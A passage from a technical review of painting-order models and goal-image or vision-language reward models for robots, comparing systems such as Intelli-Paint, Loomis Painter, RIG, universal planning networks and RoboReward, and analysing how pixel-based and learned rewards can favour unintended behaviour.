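The procedure keeps a stroke only if it lowers the L2 distance by more than the penalty for including it. Singh and colleagues report that this reduced the number of strokes by roughly 60–80% without visible loss of quality. The remaining strokes keep their original order. But the procedure also fine-tunes each finished painting on pixel distance, the kind of objective the paper criticises in earlier work.

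Singh and colleagues compared the system with four others, including Paint Transformer, a network that predicts sets of strokes, and a program that optimises all the strokes by gradient descent. They gave each about 300 strokes (330 for the gradient program and 360 for Paint Transformer, because of their grids). They also asked 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare pairs of painting sequences, using 100 randomly chosen sequences of faces and birds, and pick the one that looked more like human painting. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which raters preferred Intelli-Paint to the system in that row:

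| System | Cars: pixel error | Cars: perceptual error | Birds: pixel error | Birds: perceptual error | Preferred Intelli-Paint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 97.85 | 0.67 | 96.14 | 0.76 | 83.11% |
| Singh and Zheng | 79.98 | 0.55 | 68.46 | 0.55 | 69.09% |
| Gradient optimisation | 76.52 | 0.54 | 67.90 | 0.53 | 75.41% |
| Paint Transformer | 87.78 | 0.57 | 82.43 | 0.56 | 86.50% |
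| Intelli-Paint | 56.92 | 0.44 | 50.94 | 0.45 | – |

Intelli-Paint adjusts its strokes to each test photograph by minimising L2 distance, and neither of the other two reinforcement learning agents does this. Its lower errors therefore do not show that a human-like order produces better pictures. Planning a painting takes 72 seconds with this step and under one second without it. Intelli-Paint's lead over the gradient program is more informative, because that program also optimises each picture, for about seven minutes.

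The ratings may also reflect the number of strokes, not just their order. Singh and colleagues gave each system enough strokes to reach a similar pixel error, then showed every sequence as a ten-second animation. Intelli-Paint needs far fewer strokes. In a separate estimate, the other systems needed about 780 to 1,290 strokes to match the perceptual quality of 250 Intelli-Paint strokes. Their animations therefore had to show many more strokes in the same ten seconds, which could look mechanical in any order.

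Further ratings support this suspicion. Raters preferred the full system to a version without layers in 89.20% of comparisons, to one without attention windows in 77.39%, and to one that kept redundant strokes in 84.54%. The animations in the attention-window test also marked the area being painted, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Removing redundant strokes hardly changes the plan's order, but it strongly affected raters' preferences. None of these versions omitted only the movement and colour penalties, so it is unknown whether raters notice their effect.

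Singh and colleagues excluded workers who gave inconsistent answers to a repeated question, but did not require painting experience. The study therefore measured what the general public thinks human painting looks like. When they published the work at a conference in 2022, they added a version of the study in which raters also saw a recording of a human painter. They also changed "human-like" in the title to "human-intelligible", and wrote in the supplement that they do not claim the system is "truly human-like". They considered asking people to tell its paintings from human ones, but recordings of human painters are usually easy to identify because they show a hand, or the artist zooming in on a digital canvas.

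### Two opposite orders, both called human-like

In the example of sky, coat and eyes, the best order with the importance mask at γ = 0.9 was eyes, coat, sky. Intelli-Paint's layers put the sky first, and a discounted pixel loss in the second layer would then favour the coat over the eyes, which exactly reverses that order. Yet both groups call their planning human-like, Schaldenbrand and Oh because the subject emerges early, and Singh and colleagues because it is painted after the background.

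The studies do not settle which is right, because they measured different things. Schaldenbrand and Oh's raters chose the unfinished painting that looked most like a face. Intelli-Paint would probably do badly on that test with portraits, because it roughly outlines the face first, then shades where the eyes and mouth will go, and adds the features last. Singh and colleagues asked which sequence looked more like human painting, but did not include the importance mask in their comparison. An agent can improve on either measure by doing worse on the other.

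Recordings of artists suggest that neither order is standard. *Painting Many Pasts* (Zhao et al., 2020) collected 117 digital and 116 watercolour time-lapse videos, mostly of landscapes and still lifes. Its examples include similar scenes in which each artist filled in the house, sky and field in a different order. Some artists may finish one object before starting the next, while others do a little on each in turn. More commonly, artists used broad strokes before fine ones and worked on one or a few regions at a time.

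Singh and colleagues cite this work as support for both penalties. It supports the movement penalty reasonably well, but the evidence for the colour penalty is much weaker, because Zhao and colleagues do not report how often painters change colour, and they list drastic changes of colour and composition among the difficulties of digital recordings. They also cut preliminary sketching from the videos, so their examples cannot show how often painters outline the subject before filling in the background. Singh and colleagues also cite an online tutorial to support painting in layers.

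The order of painting also depends on the medium and technique. *Loomis Painter* (2025) reports that its generated pencil drawings begin with outlines and hatching, while its colour paintings usually progress from background to foreground, as in traditional practice. *Inverse Painting* (2024) says artists typically work from back to front, but its training examples were acrylic paintings in similar styles. *LineArt* (2024) describes a classical method in which the artist first lays out light, shadow and form in grey across the picture, rather than starting with the subject or the background, and then adds colour in thin transparent layers.

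Starting with the background also avoids painting over finished objects. *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (2026) gives this reason for instructing its agents to paint the sky and ground first. One of Nakano's agents, trained only to match the finished picture, shaded the background first, then painted the shape of the face, the hair and finally the eyes. An agent can therefore adopt this order without being rewarded for painting like a human.

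Later researchers have mostly developed the idea of painting by region. In *Segmentation-Based Parametric Painting*, Ladron de Guevara, Fisher and Hertzmann (2023) divide a photograph into areas such as buildings and foliage and optimise the strokes for each area in turn. They cite research on drawing to argue that artists have to work piece by piece, because people see sharply only at the centre of their gaze and have limited working memory. But they also say that painters use different strategies, and their program lets the user decide how much detail each region receives. Their most realistic style does not use the regions. In their study, 30 people compared the realism and appeal of finished pictures, so it provides no evidence about the order of painting.

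*PaintCopilot* (2026) describes a model trained on sequences of 300 to 400 strokes to continue a partly finished portrait. The paper explains that no large collection of recorded strokes exists, so a program generated the sequences. It painted 15 kinds of region in a fixed order, from large structures to fine facial details, and used DINO's attention as a measure of visual importance to decide where strokes should go. The model can learn to follow this procedure very closely, but that would not show that painters work the same way.

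## Painting-process models: learning the order from human recordings

A model can learn the order of painting from recordings of people at work, rather than relying on hand-designed rewards and restrictions as Intelli-Paint does. What it learns depends on what the recordings contain. A drawing program can store every movement of the pen, whereas a video shows only how the canvas changes, and the painter's hand usually blocks part of the view.

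In *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings* (2017), Ha and Eck trained Sketch-RNN on pen movements from QuickDraw, which stores each sketch as a list of points in the order the person drew them. The network learns to predict the next movement and whether the pen stays on the paper, so it produces new sketches stroke by stroke. Researchers who wanted to model painting had no comparable collection of brush strokes, so they turned to video.

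### Learning from time-lapse videos

Zhao and colleagues trained a network on time-lapse recordings of digital and watercolour paintings. It receives the finished painting, the current canvas and a list of random numbers, and predicts how much each pixel will change by the next frame. To capture the variety among artists, the researchers designed the network so that different random numbers can produce different painting orders. They argue that reinforcement learning painters need careful hand-engineering and are not optimised to produce varied or realistic sequences.

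Pixel distance can also favor an unrealistic painting video over a plausible one. Suppose a picture has a black sky and a black field of equal size, on a white canvas, and the artist paints the sky first. Halfway through, the sky is finished and the field is blank. A video that starts with the field is equally plausible, but its halfway frame is wrong at every pixel, with an average L1 error of 1. If the whole picture instead fades in slowly, which is not how anyone paints, the error at that point is only 0.5. Zhao and colleagues found this bias in their tests. When they drew only a few samples from their model, a simpler network that made blurry videos came closer to the real recordings in L1 distance.

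Their model and an earlier video-synthesis system also tied in L1 distance, even when the researchers took the closest of 2,000 samples from each. But 158 people who compared random samples from the two systems found the new model's videos more realistic 91% of the time. They preferred real recordings to the model's videos in only 55% of comparisons. The raters saw just the centre of each painting, so these comparisons provide little evidence of whether the model painted the whole canvas in a convincing order.

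### Adapting image and video generators

Later systems adapt diffusion models to the task. Inverse Painting compares the canvas with the finished painting, selects a region to work on next, fills it in and repeats. PaintsUndo reconstructs the drawing process for digital pictures, mainly in anime style, and represents how far the work has progressed with a single number. PaintsAlter extends this approach to a video generator and can produce both earlier and later stages of a drawing.

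In *ProcessPainter*, Song, Ye and colleagues (2024) had only 95 painting sequences from three artists. They first trained their model on 30,000 synthetic sequences of eight frames each, made by running 10,000 images through three stroke-based programs, including Huang and colleagues' Learning to Paint agent. They also made sequences that add whole objects to the canvas from nearest to farthest, the reverse of the order that Inverse Painting treats as typical. They then tuned a small set of additional weights for each artist.

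Much of what ProcessPainter learned about painting order therefore came from programs designed to match a finished image, so the image-matching objective influenced the model through its training data instead of a reward. *AnimatePainter* (2025) uses no recordings. It generates its training sequences with a stroke renderer and uses estimated depth to guide the order.

### Loomis Painter: from finished picture to blank canvas

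*Loomis Painter*, which researchers at the University of Trento released in November 2025, learns from recordings of people in all its painting-specific training. The researchers collected 737 tutorials from YouTube:

| Medium | Videos | Average length | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrylic | 81 | 40 minutes | Photorealistic landscapes |
| Oil | 151 | 30 minutes | Mostly impressionist landscapes |
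| Pencil | 298 | 12 minutes | Various |
| Loomis portraits | 207 | 20 minutes | Heads, in pencil |

The portraits follow a method by the illustrator Andrew Loomis, in which the artist constructs a head from guidelines that help get the proportions right. These guidelines are a good reason to use recordings. They do not appear in the photograph, so drawing them may increase the distance between the canvas and the target. A discounted image-matching reward would discourage an agent from drawing lines it would later have to erase or cover, but a model that imitates recordings can learn to draw them.

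To remove the artist from the footage, the researchers split each video into ten-second segments and sample 30 frames from each. They mask hands and brushes, then take each pixel's median colour across the frames where it is unmasked. If something hides part of the canvas for a whole segment, they fill the gap from the previous segment.

They then fine-tune Wan 2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters that takes an image as the first frame and generates the rest of the video. In a painting video, the finished picture comes last, so they reverse the recordings. The model learns to start with the finished picture and gradually remove paint until the canvas is blank. Playing the result backwards gives a video of the painting process.

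Reversing the videos also puts the finished picture first, where the generator gets the most accurate information, because Wan compresses later frames in groups of four but leaves the first uncompressed. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained one model on reversed videos and another on videos in their natural order, for the same length of time. Reversal lowered the average LPIPS distance to the artist's frames from 0.42 to 0.39. In one example, the model trained in natural order left part of the picture unfinished.

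The training loss is a squared error, but it does not favour a slow fade the way an ordinary L2 loss would. During training, the program mixes a compressed recording x₁ with random noise x₀ to get

xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀, with t between 0 and 1.

The network receives this mixture and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the recording. To generate a video, the program starts from noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps. Different starting noise can lead to different videos, so the model can produce one plausible order instead of an average of several.

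### Comparing a generated video with a recording

The Trento researchers compared each generated frame with the recorded frame at the closest stage of the painting. They also introduced the Perceptual Distance Profile, a curve that shows how far each frame is from the finished painting. They stretch the generated and recorded videos to the same length and measure the L2 distance between the two curves, so a lower score means that the pictures approached completion at a similar pace. The first version of the paper gives these results, with LPIPS as the distance for both profile scores:

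| System | LPIPS distance from the artist's frames | DINOv2 similarity to the artist's frames | Profile score | Profile score with start and end aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Painting | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.320 | 1.075 |
| ProcessPainter | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.174 | 0.176 |
| PaintsUndo | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.162 | 0.176 |
| Loomis Painter | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.098 | 0.160 |

Loomis Painter leads on every measure, but the last column shows a much smaller advantage over ProcessPainter and PaintsUndo. Aligning the start and end of the curves removes the effect of how accurately each system reproduces the finished picture. Most of Loomis Painter's lead in the profile score therefore seems to come from its better final picture, not from a more human pace. (Inverse Painting's last figure is probably inflated, because the alignment divides by the total progress in the video, and this system often got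 stuck on the sky or background.)

The profile also ignores what the artist paints when. If the left and right halves of a picture contribute equally to the distance, painting the left half first gives the same curve as painting the right half first. The losses that make up the curve, L₀ to L_T, also determine the return of Huang and colleagues' agent, so for a given distance and number of steps, two sequences with the same curve would earn that agent the same return at any discount factor. A slow fade could match an artist's curve perfectly if it ran at the right speed, because its distance from the finished picture passes through every value between the starting distance and zero.

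Frame-by-frame comparison is sensitive to order, but it penalises a model for departing from the recorded order, even if another artist might have painted in the model's order. The two approaches have opposite faults, and neither directly measures whether a sequence is plausible.

A revised version of the paper added a study in which people chose between videos from two systems. Loomis Painter won 95.6% of its comparisons with PaintsUndo, 96.2% with ProcessPainter and 78.7% with Inverse Painting. The automatic measures also ranked Loomis Painter first, but they were a poor guide to the order of the other three. Inverse Painting came last on every automatic measure but second with people, beating PaintsUndo by 58.6% to 27.2% and ProcessPainter by 63.4% to 28.0%, with the rest ties. The choice of pictures may explain part of this reversal, because the raters judged works such as a landscape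 by Monet, whereas the automatic tests used tutorial videos.

### Realistic videos and usable strokes

A convincing video of a painting being made does not give an artist enough information to reproduce it. *Birth of a Painting* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that video models typically change patches of the image from frame to frame, without the stroke-level variation of human painting. The results are difficult to reproduce with a real brush or in painting software. The training data may be one reason. Loomis Painter uses 81 evenly spaced frames from each recording, so frames from a 40-minute tutorial are about half a minute apart, and many different sets of strokes could produce the change between them. The Trento researchers acknowledge that artists would also need to know which colours and tools to use, how to mix the colours and how to apply them.

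*Birth of a Painting* instead reconstructs a picture from explicit strokes. Each is a Bézier curve with a width and colour at either end, a transparency and a code for its texture. Separate smudge strokes blend paint that is already on the canvas. In conventional painting software, a smudging brush carries colour B across a canvas of colour C, and at each point along the stroke the two change by

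new C = a·B + (1 − a)·C

new B = b·B + (1 − b)·new C.

Suppose a brush carrying white (1) moves across black (0), with a and b both 0.5. The canvas values along the stroke are 0.5, 0.375, 0.28 and so on, a smooth gradient from light to dark. An agent with flat strokes would need many of them to produce the same gradient. Jiang and colleagues use a modified version of this rule that lets them optimise all the points on a stroke together.

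However, the program's designers chose the order of these strokes instead of deriving it from recordings. The program fits strokes to the whole picture, then to finer and finer grids of patches, and at each level it applies paint, adds texture and smudges. This resembles the grid method that Singh and Zheng criticised in painting agents, although it includes smudging, which people also do. Even so, a painter or robot could follow its strokes more easily than Loomis Painter's frames.

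### Mapping where and when the canvas changes

*Painting Change Map as guidance for generating painting processes* (Pobitzer, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. The first predicts a sequence of maps from the finished picture, and the second turns the maps into a video. Each map records when each pixel last changed, on a scale of 1,000 steps, but leaves out the colour of the stroke and how the paint behaves. Users can also edit where changes occur, for example to remove only a mountain while the rest of the painting stays in place. Three of the four researchers also worked on Loomis Painter.

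The map allows for techniques that the earlier systems represent poorly. Pobitzer and colleagues point out that Inverse Painting paints objects such as the sky and mountains one at a time, whereas a painter may begin with an underpainting that crosses their boundaries. PaintsUndo's single number for progress cannot represent a canvas with a finished background and an untouched figure.

But the map depends on pixel differences. A pixel counts as changed if its colour moves by more than 0.13 between frames, measured as L2 distance across the three colour channels. If all three channels change equally, each must change by more than about 0.075, so a very thin transparent glaze might go undetected. The researchers also discard any change that affects more than 5% of the canvas at once, since this usually means the camera or canvas moved.

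They tested the system on 16 acrylic paintings, comparing its frames with the artist's. They also supplied maps computed from the real recordings, to see how much better it would do if it knew the artist's order:

| System | LPIPS distance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Loomis Painter | 0.44 | 3,153 |
| Predicted maps with outlines | 0.45 | 3,127 |
| Maps from the real recording, without outlines | 0.28 | 814 |
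| Outlines from the real recording, without maps | 0.21 | 593 |
| Both from the real recording | 0.21 | 450 |

The outlines come from each unfinished canvas and reveal much of what the artist had painted by then, so the maps without outlines are more informative about order. Knowing only where and when the artist worked reduced the squared error by 74% compared with the predicted maps. Most of the error in the full system therefore seems to come from painting areas at different times from the artist. The test does not show whether those times were also implausible.

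### Whose order the model learns

Imitation needs no hand-written reward for order, but what counts as a human order then depends on which recordings are chosen. Pencil drawings make up more than two-thirds of Loomis Painter's collection, which includes few artists, according to the paper. The selection favoured videos with a still camera and little canvas movement. The people in them were also teaching, and may have worked more methodically than they would alone.

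The model has trouble outside this range. Its acrylic examples are all landscapes, and it fails when asked to paint a portrait in acrylic. The version that wasn't specially trained on photographs moved a sitter's head during the painting. The model also learned things unrelated to painting. The program that removes hands misses their shadows, so generated pencil drawings sometimes have dark smudges, usually at the bottom right, where a right-handed artist's hand would often rest.

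The choice of recordings also affects comparisons between systems. After the researchers fine-tuned PaintsUndo on their own collection, its LPIPS distance fell from 0.66 to 0.50 on acrylic paintings and from 0.60 to 0.47 on oils. Loomis Painter scored 0.44 on acrylics and 0.45 on oils. Fine-tuning closed about three-quarters of the gap for acrylics and almost nine-tenths for oils, so much of Loomis Painter's original advantage on these paintings came from training on the type of tutorial video used in the test.

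A larger and more varied collection would help, as would a measure that allows more than one right answer. In *PPJudge*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) filmed hundreds of art students and collected about 15,000 painting processes, along with 10,000 synthetic ones from ProcessPainter and PaintsUndo. Fifteen experts scored them from 1 to 10 on eight attributes, such as how smoothly the colours developed and whether the painter added detail progressively. The researchers then trained a model to predict the experts' average scores. Its rank correlation with those scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.80, depending on the attribute.

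This comes closer than distances between frames to measuring how people judge a painting process. But the model's score would be another proxy if a developer used it as a reward. The experts' criteria favour gradual changes of colour and penalise excessive corrections. A slow fade would meet both criteria as written. A painter who completes a grey underpainting and then adds colour might lose points for an abrupt change.

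## Robots rewarded for matching a goal image

A robot has to change the scene that its camera shows, whereas a painting agent produces the image itself. A user who wants a cup moved to a shelf can put it there once by hand, photograph the scene and give the robot the photograph as its goal. The robot earns more reward the more closely its camera view matches the photograph. The user doesn't have to write a separate reward for each task or fit sensors to track the cup. But the robot's arm usually appears in the picture too, and an image distance includes differences in the arm along with everything else in view.

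### A large arm and a small puck

Suppose a robot has to push a puck across a table and then return its arm to the position in the goal photograph. The arm covers 400 pixels of the camera image and the puck covers 20, and both differ from the table by 0.5 in brightness. If the arm is out of place, the 400 pixels where it is and the 400 where it should be are all wrong, which adds 800 × 0.5² = 200 to the squared error. A misplaced puck adds only 40 × 0.5² = 10. Moving the arm to its goal position therefore removes 95% of the initial error of 210, even if the puck never moves.

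If the reward were the fall in error, as it was for Huang and colleagues' painting agent, an undiscounted robot would still do slightly better to finish the job, by 210 to 200. But the two robot systems described next base the reward at each step on the distance itself. These rewards do not cancel, so the robot also pays for time spent far from the goal image. Suppose an episode lasts 50 steps, the arm needs 5 steps to reach its goal position, and pushing the puck into place takes 15:

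| Behaviour | Steps × error | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Park the arm and stay there | 5 × 210 + 45 × 10 | −1,500 |
| Push the puck, then park the arm | 15 × 210 + 5 × 200 + 30 × 0 | −4,150 |

The robot earns more by never touching the puck. Pushing it would pay only if the episode lasted more than 315 steps.

Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Planning Networks*, call a reward for matching raw pixels both overconstrained and uninformative. It is overconstrained because it depends on the arm's position even if the user only cares about the puck. It is uninformative because the error stays the same until the puck begins to overlap its target position. The same problem occurs with the circles that Ganin and colleagues used to explain SPIRAL's results.

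### Practising on imagined goals

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, compared images through a learned code instead. Their system, RIG, first collects camera images while the robot moves about without a goal. It uses them to train a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image s into a short list of numbers, z, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from that list. Training maximises

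(average log-probability of s given z) − β × (divergence of z's distribution from a standard bell curve).

The first term favours accurate reconstructions. The second pulls the codes towards a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and β sets the strength of the pull. The robot's reward is then

r = −‖z − z_g‖,

where z is the code of the current view and z_g is the code of the goal.

This can correct the imbalance between the arm and the puck, because describing a large object doesn't take more numbers than describing a small one. Two numbers can describe the gripper's position on the table, and two more can describe the puck's. The pull towards the bell curve probably also keeps the ranges of these numbers similar, so that the puck's position counts about as much as the arm's.

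The VAE also allows the robot to practise without a user. RIG draws a random code, treats it as an imagined goal and has the robot try to reach it. Because RIG calculates the reward from codes, it can also recalculate the reward for old experience with a different goal. RIG keeps training the VAE on new images because the robot gradually reaches situations that the original images did not cover, for which the codes could be arbitrary.

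Nair and colleagues compared three rewards for training a simulated robot to push a puck, leaving the rest of RIG unchanged. The robot learned faster with the distance between codes than with pixel error. An imagined goal has no photograph, so the researchers used the decoder to generate an image for the pixel reward. The third reward, which can be interpreted as the probability of the goal's code, weighted each number in the code by the encoder's certainty about it. It did much worse than the plain distance, perhaps because very small uncertainties produced enormous rewards. The researchers also found that distances in an ordinary autoencoder, which lacks the bell-curve term, often led to no meaningful behaviour.

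The researchers then used a real robot arm and measured by hand how far the puck ended up from its goal in 15 trials. The average distance was 4.5 cm for RIG (standard deviation 2.5 cm) and 14.9 cm for a baseline trained on pixel error (standard deviation 5.4 cm). The baseline also received raw images instead of codes and substituted goals differently, so its reward may account for only part of the gap. The hand measurements were important because the researchers could not track the puck during training, and their learning curve for this task shows only the proxy reward.

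On a simulated task with two pucks, RIG did better than an agent whose reward used the objects' true positions. Nair and colleagues suggest that the true-position reward, though exact, was harder to learn from because it had local minima, where any small movement makes the reward worse.

RIG's codes still come from pixels, and Srinivas and colleagues warn that a network trained to reconstruct images may discard things that are not visually prominent. In the example, leaving out the puck would spoil only 20 pixels of the reconstruction, compared with 400 for the arm. If β is high enough, the VAE may achieve a lower loss by omitting the puck, and then moving the puck would not affect the reward. RIG evidently encoded the puck in these experiments, but a small object in a cluttered kitchen might be harder to retain.

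### Features learned through planning

A universal planning network (UPN) learns its features without reconstructing images. It has an encoder, f, that converts an image to features, and a forward model that predicts how an action will change those features. Given the current image and a goal image, the network starts with a random plan of actions. It predicts the features at the end of the plan, measures their distance from the goal image's features, and adjusts all the actions to reduce that distance. It repeats these steps many times, for example 40.

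Srinivas and colleagues then compare the plan with what an expert did in the same situation, and adjust the encoder and forward model so that planning would have come closer to the expert's actions. A feature is useful to the network only if it helps the planner find those actions. Once the encoder is trained, another agent can learn by reinforcement learning from the reward

r = −‖f(current image) − f(goal image)‖²,

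which the researchers modified slightly in practice and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

"Universal Planning Networks" tested this reward on a simulated three-joint arm that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The agent succeeded in 69.84% of trials with a fixed goal and 71.12% with varying goals. None of the alternatives exceeded 51.1%, including the expert that supplied the demonstrations and an agent rewarded with a VAE's features. Rewards based on features from two ordinary imitation learners failed almost completely. With a fixed goal, the agent did not receive the goal's features as an input, so better features could help only through the reward. However, the UPN had also learned from the expert's actions, while the VAE had learned only from the images in the demonstrations.

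The UPN's distances accounted for obstacles. Some positions close to the arm's starting point had larger distances than some farther away, because an obstacle was in the way. Srinivas and colleagues also trained a UPN on a simple point-shaped robot and used its features to reward a simulated four-legged "ant" for walking around obstacles. The ant did much better than one rewarded for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal, even though that reward used the goal's true position.

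Good features did not prevent every unwanted behaviour. When the researchers used a UPN reward to train a simulated humanoid and ended the episode whenever it fell, the humanoid moved close to the side walls and used them to keep its balance instead of heading for the goal. Because the rewards were between 0 and 1, it could earn more by surviving longer. The researchers solved this by adding a reward for staying upright, which they gradually reduced.

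### Steps needed and visual likeness

Distances that account for obstacles are similar to temporal distance, the number of steps a robot needs to get from one state to another. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) define temporal distance, d(s, g), as the smallest expected time to reach goal g from state s. If an agent receives −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, it maximises its undiscounted return by taking as few steps as possible.

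In the puck example, the two measures rank the half-finished states in opposite orders:

| State | Squared error from the goal image | Steps still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Arm parked, puck not moved | 10 | 20 |
| Puck in place, arm not parked | 200 | 5 |

The number of steps between two scenes depends on what the robot can do as well as on how the scenes look. Switching on a lamp can change every pixel in one step. A ball on the wrong side of a glass wall may be a few pixels from its goal but many steps away. The number of steps can also differ by direction. A robot can knock over a glass of water in one step, but no sequence of steps will put the water back. L2 distance, the code distances in RIG and the feature distances in a UPN are all the same in both directions, so none of them can fully represent this difference.

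However, measuring distance in steps doesn't identify what the user cares about. The distance is zero only when the whole state matches the goal, so the arm still has to return to its position in the photograph. The arm may also knock something over by taking the quickest route.

More accurate step distances may not help an agent much either. Sakib and colleagues studied simulated robots that learn to navigate mazes from recorded data. In an existing method, a network estimates each goal's distances from up to 256 landmarks, and the agent receives the list of distances as a description of the goal. A program can calculate these distances exactly in a maze, so the researchers replaced the estimates with exact values and kept the rest of the training the same.

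Using the exact distances made no statistically distinguishable difference to the success rate in six of nine comparisons. It raised the rate by 6.4 and 19.5 percentage points in two of the others and lowered it by 8.2 points in the third. When the researchers corrupted the distances to faraway goals enough to partly reverse their ranking (a correlation of −0.41 with the true distances), success in one large maze fell by only about 5 or 6 points, within the range of chance. Giving the agent a more detailed encoding of its own position had a much larger effect, raising success in that maze from 32% to 84% with one of the two learning algorithms.

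Some of the comparisons used only two to five training runs and had wide margins of error, so they cannot rule out moderate effects. The study also tested how the agent receives its goal and did not use the distances as a reward. The robots received coordinates and other measurements of their state instead of camera images. The results therefore do not establish whether a reward based on steps is better than one based on pixels, but they show that an agent may fail for reasons that a better description of the goal cannot fix.

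### Replacing the photograph with an instruction

A user can describe the task in words instead of specifying the arm's final position. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, can then use a video of the robot to score how well it followed the instruction.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two such models to score each attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Large collections of robot videos consist mostly of successes, so the researchers created failures from them by pairing a video with an instruction the robot had not carried out, or by cutting it off before the robot had finished. Without these examples, the smaller model's average error on their benchmark rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points.

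The larger RoboReward model had the lowest error of the 22 models tested, at 0.665 points, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, had an error of 0.906. The RoboReward model's accuracy was uneven, though, and its error reached 1.394 points on videos of one two-armed robot.

Lee and colleagues also used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks. They tested each trained policy in 20 trials:

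| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

With so few trials, the gap between RoboReward and a person is five successes on one task and two on the other. In simulation, a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts correlated at 0.83 with the success of the policy trained with it.

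The RoboReward prompt printed in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) includes the instruction to "judge only the final state", so RoboReward has the same limitation as a reward for a finished painting. If the monkey ends up on the towel, the robot should get the same score whether or not it knocked over a cup on the way, unless the cup is part of the instruction.

Several later models judge an attempt while it is still in progress. *Robometer* (2026) describes a model that estimates progress and success after each frame and learns to identify which of two attempts got further. *Large Reward Models* (2026) compares four reward models by training one policy on each in simulation. The policy trained on the paper's own model succeeded most often, at 59%, compared with 57% for Robometer, 53% for RoboReward and 51% for the fourth model. With only one policy per reward model, differences this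 small are weak evidence that one reward model is better than another.

### Rising scores for a video in reverse

A progress model could score perfectly on videos of successful attempts by ignoring the robot and counting frames, because progress and time increase together in these videos. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du et al., 2026) tested for this by playing successful attempts forwards and then backwards. A good model's progress estimate should rise and then fall, while a frame counter's would keep rising.

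Their benchmark covers 35 tasks for two-armed robots, in simulation and in the real world. Some of the results, on a scale where 100 is best, are:

| Model | Progress, forwards only | Progress, forwards then backwards | Chooses the right instruction | Follows mistakes and recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.5 | 96.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 |
| Flora | 94.2 | 83.4 | 69.5 | 26.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.4 | 81.4 | 52.8 | 23.3 |
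| Robometer | 86.1 | 89.4 | 29.3 | 24.8 |
| TOPReward (larger version) | 93.6 | 25.3 | 25.6 | 16.0 |
| RoboReward (larger version) | 83.4 | 43.0 | 12.8 | 2.6 |

TOPReward estimates progress using the probability that a general vision-language model would call the task complete. It did well on forward videos but badly on the combined test, which averages the results for forward and backward videos. If it scored about 94 on the forward half, it must have scored about −43 on the backward half, so its estimate of progress tended to rise as the robot's work was undone.

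The third column shows how often a model scored a successful video higher under the correct instruction than under any of four altered ones, which changed the object, action, placement or some other requirement. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol, which tracked progress almost perfectly, was right less than half the time. Many errors involved changes to the object, so a robot trained on these scores might earn nearly full reward for moving the wrong thing.

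No model was reliable on the last test. A model passes the test for a given attempt only if its score falls when the robot makes a mistake and then changes in the right direction at every later stage. If each change were equally likely to be up or down, the model would pass about 17% of the time. Several models raised their scores while the robot was trying to correct a mistake and did not lower them when the correction failed.

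RoboReward's low results are partly due to the format of the test. RoboReward was designed to give one whole-number score at the end of an attempt, so it often produces ties, which count against it. Liu and colleagues also gave it zero on two consistency measures that they could not apply to whole-number scores, which lowered its overall rank. None of these tests involved training a robot on the scores.

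### Collisions and spills that earn reward

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that existing reward models also overlook how a robot does its work. They tested three models on recordings of real robots and compared the models' rankings with those of human evaluators. The models agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52–62% for using tools, compared with 50% for guessing.

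In one of the researchers' own recordings, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards. In another, a robot spilled nuts while pouring them onto a plate, and two of the models kept raising the reward.

Tian and colleagues blame the shortage of recorded failures. They tested this by adding examples of failures to one model's prompt. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding videos improved agreement by about 8% on simple tasks. Agreement on the hardest tasks improved by about 10%, but only when the examples also included a reward for each moment of the failed attempt. The cause could instead be that videos lack information about force and touch, but Tian and colleagues reply that people judge the same videos accurately without it.

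### Fitting features to what a person cares about

More examples of failure help only if someone decides what counts as a failure. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should explicitly match a robot's internal description of a task to a person's, since people ultimately judge the result. A robot carrying coffee might track how efficiently it moves, while the person also cares whether the mug stays upright.

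*What Matters to You?* (2023) treats this as a learning problem and defines a robot's visual features as aligned to the extent that they match the person's sense of which videos are similar. Like the standard tests of LPIPS and DreamSim, this definition uses triplets, but similarity is based on one user's view of a task. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) likewise uses a person's preferences to adjust the robot's visual features, so nobody has to list the relevant features by hand.

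In the puck example, suppose the user says that the scene with the puck in place and the arm elsewhere is closer to the goal than the scene with the arm parked and the puck untouched. The first scene has a pixel error of 200 and the second has an error of 10, so a weighted pixel distance can rank the scenes the same way only if it gives puck pixels more than 20 times the weight of arm pixels. But the robot can't learn from this answer whether a glass at the edge of the table matters, because the glass was the same in both scenes. To learn that, it needs the user to compare scenes in which the glass differs.

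### When the camera misleads people

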